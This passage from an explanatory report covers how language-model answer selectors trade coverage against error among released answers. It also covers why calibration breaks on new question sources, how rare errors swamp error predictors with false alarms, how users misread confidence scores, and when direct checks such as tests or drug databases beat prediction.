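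K(1 − κ) / (κγ²)

Giving the vendor more freedom to choose a rule makes more work for the auditor, but the increase is smaller when the vendor promises high coverage. In the paper's simulations with four score ranges, the extra work was 4.4 times smaller at 90% coverage than at 50%. The paper also shows that the rule that looks best on the audit data tends to look better than it is. A buyer can avoid most of these problems by requiring the vendor to name one cut-off, then testing it on fresh cases.

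### Two error rates, and the assumption behind both

"At most 3% errors" can mean two different things. One is selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. The other is the chance that a question leads to a released error, and it also depends on coverage:

P(released and wrong) = coverage × selective risk

A system that releases 10% of its answers and gets 30% of those wrong has a 3% chance of releasing an error on any given question. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 3%, but a doctor who reads one of the released answers has a 30% chance of reading a wrong one. Some statistical methods for abstention control only the chance of releasing an error, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. Someone who will act on an answer should ask for the selective risk, which is the error rate among released answers.

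In their own experiment, they trained a copy of Qwen3 14B to judge 8,000 of the model's trivia answers, then used it to decide which new answers to release. On new questions from TriviaQA, the dataset it had learned from, it did better than the model's own P(True) score after calibration. Averaged over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and selective risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a set of Google search questions, the same selector released wrong answers to only about 4% of all questions, but it released so few answers that these errors made up 43% of them.

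If a system releases an answer only when its estimated probability of being correct is above 0.85, fewer than 15% of the released answers should be wrong. At that threshold, 11.3% of the answers the selector released on TriviaQA were wrong, compared with 33.8% on NQ-Open. The selector ranked the NQ-Open answers decently, with an AUROC of 0.787, but its conversion from scores to probabilities came from TriviaQA and was inaccurate on NQ-Open. Under the cost rule, it would have been better to answer none of the NQ-Open questions than to use this threshold.

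(Terven and colleagues marked answers by exact match, which rejects some right ones. A partial human review moved the NQ-Open result closer to break-even without making it positive.)

Every guarantee in this section assumes what statisticians call exchangeability, which here means that future questions come from the same source as the checked ones, in the same mix, and that the model stays the same. If a hospital sets its cut-off using questions from the heart clinic, this assumption fails for the children's ward, so the hospital has no guarantee there. An unannounced update to the model removes the guarantee everywhere. The practical remedy is to keep checking a random sample of released answers and to set the cut-off again when the error rate drifts.

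Terven and colleagues also tried training the model itself to abstain, by rewarding it according to the threshold in the prompt, but the results were inconsistent across twelve runs. One likely obstacle is that this training compares several responses to the same question. If the model doesn't abstain in any of them, a higher threshold lowers every reward equally and the comparison doesn't change, so the model learns nothing about the threshold.

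When a score is low, a system can withhold the answer or look for more evidence and try again. In *AB-RAG*, a small study by Kamthan (2026), the model fetches further documents until its confidence is high enough or its budget runs out. On one set of factual questions, 57.6% of the high-confidence answers matched the reference exactly and none of the low-confidence ones did. Low confidence was therefore a good sign that an answer was likely to be wrong, but the other answers missed the reference too often to be trusted on their score alone.

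### When errors are rare

Suppose a strong model gives 1,000 answers and 10 are wrong. A predictor catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the right answers.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Released | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 107 flagged answers, only 8 are wrong, so more than nine in ten flags are false alarms even though the predictor is quite good. It flags just 10% of the 990 right answers, but that produces 99 false alarms, far more than the 8 wrong answers it catches.

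The predictor is still useful. It cuts the error rate among released answers from 1% to 0.22%, and a reviewer finds one error for every 13 answers checked, compared with one in 100 when checking at random. Whether that is worth the effort follows from the cost rule. A flagged answer has a 7.5% chance of being wrong and an unflagged one a 0.22% chance, so:

- If an error costs less than about 13 checks, nobody should check anything, including the flagged answers.
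- If it costs between 13 and about 450 checks, staff should check the flagged answers and release the rest.
- If it costs more than that, they should check all 1,000.

At the earlier ratio of 50 to 1, the hospital belongs in the middle group. If a mistake could kill someone, the hospital may well belong in the last group, where the predictor saves no work.

Ten errors are also too few to measure precisely what share of errors a predictor catches. If the 80% comes from catching 8 out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

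Errors were more common on the medical licensing exam that Bentegeac and colleagues gave to GPT-4o. At the cut-off described at the start of this report, the system would withhold about 710 answers, of which 240 are wrong, so a reviewer would find an error in about one in three. The selective risk of 2% among the remaining answers is probably slightly optimistic, because the cut-off was the one that worked best on those same questions. Exam questions also supply the answer options and all the relevant facts, which patients often don't.

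As models improve, applications will look less like this exam and more like the example with ten errors. Unless the predictors improve too, a growing share of the answers they flag as likely errors will be correct.

### What people make of a confidence score

A system could also release every answer with its score attached and let the reader decide. This works only if readers understand the score and act on it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *When Should I Trust This?*, with interviews, a survey and an experiment on 5,151 American chatbot users.

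The eight people interviewed understood "confidence" in several incompatible ways. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

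In the experiment, each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label or a percentage (85% or 30%). The rest saw only source icons or nothing extra. All participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

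People rated answers marked high-confidence 3.77 on average and those marked low-confidence 3.62. Right and wrong answers had almost exactly the same two averages. The confidence sign therefore affected ratings about as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. Even with a warning, people rated the answers well above the middle of the scale. Percentages, which most of the interviewees had preferred, led to the lowest initial trust of any display.

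Warren and colleagues then revealed whether the answer was right. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. The fall was somewhat larger when the chatbot had shown high confidence. They suggest that designers should err on the side of showing too little confidence.

The high and low signs in the experiment were unrelated to whether the answer was right, so the experiment couldn't show whether a reliable score would help people catch errors. Participants also judged a single screenshot and had no decision to make. Someone who uses a tool every day might learn how much to trust its scores.

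Even so, the results support having the system apply the threshold rather than leaving it to the reader. Kalai and colleagues similarly point out that withholding the answer may be better for people who ignore low-confidence warnings. If the reader sees a score, the display should include an explanation of what it means, for example that about 85 in 100 answers with this score are right.

### When to check instead of predicting

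Prediction is a substitute for checking, and it makes sense only where checking is expensive. Suppose running a program's tests costs one cent and a bug that gets through costs $50. By the cost rule, skipping the tests is worthwhile only if the program has more than a 99.98% chance of being right. Showing that a group of answers is that reliable would take about 15,000 released answers without an error. Someone would have to run the tests to confirm that, so it is much simpler to run them every time.

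The same goes for a mathematical proof written in a formal language, where a proof checker can confirm every step, and for arithmetic, database queries and quotations from a document. Before the check, a predictor can still help choose which problems to send to a stronger model or which of several programs to test first.

These checks can also miss errors. A program can pass its tests and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test. A proof checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what they intended. In both cases, a score for how much doubt remains could be useful, though it should be computed after the check.

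A drug-interaction database would settle the question about the woman on warfarin in seconds. A hospital that has one should check every such answer against it, whatever the predictor's score, and keep the predictor for questions that no database covers and that would otherwise take up a pharmacist's time.
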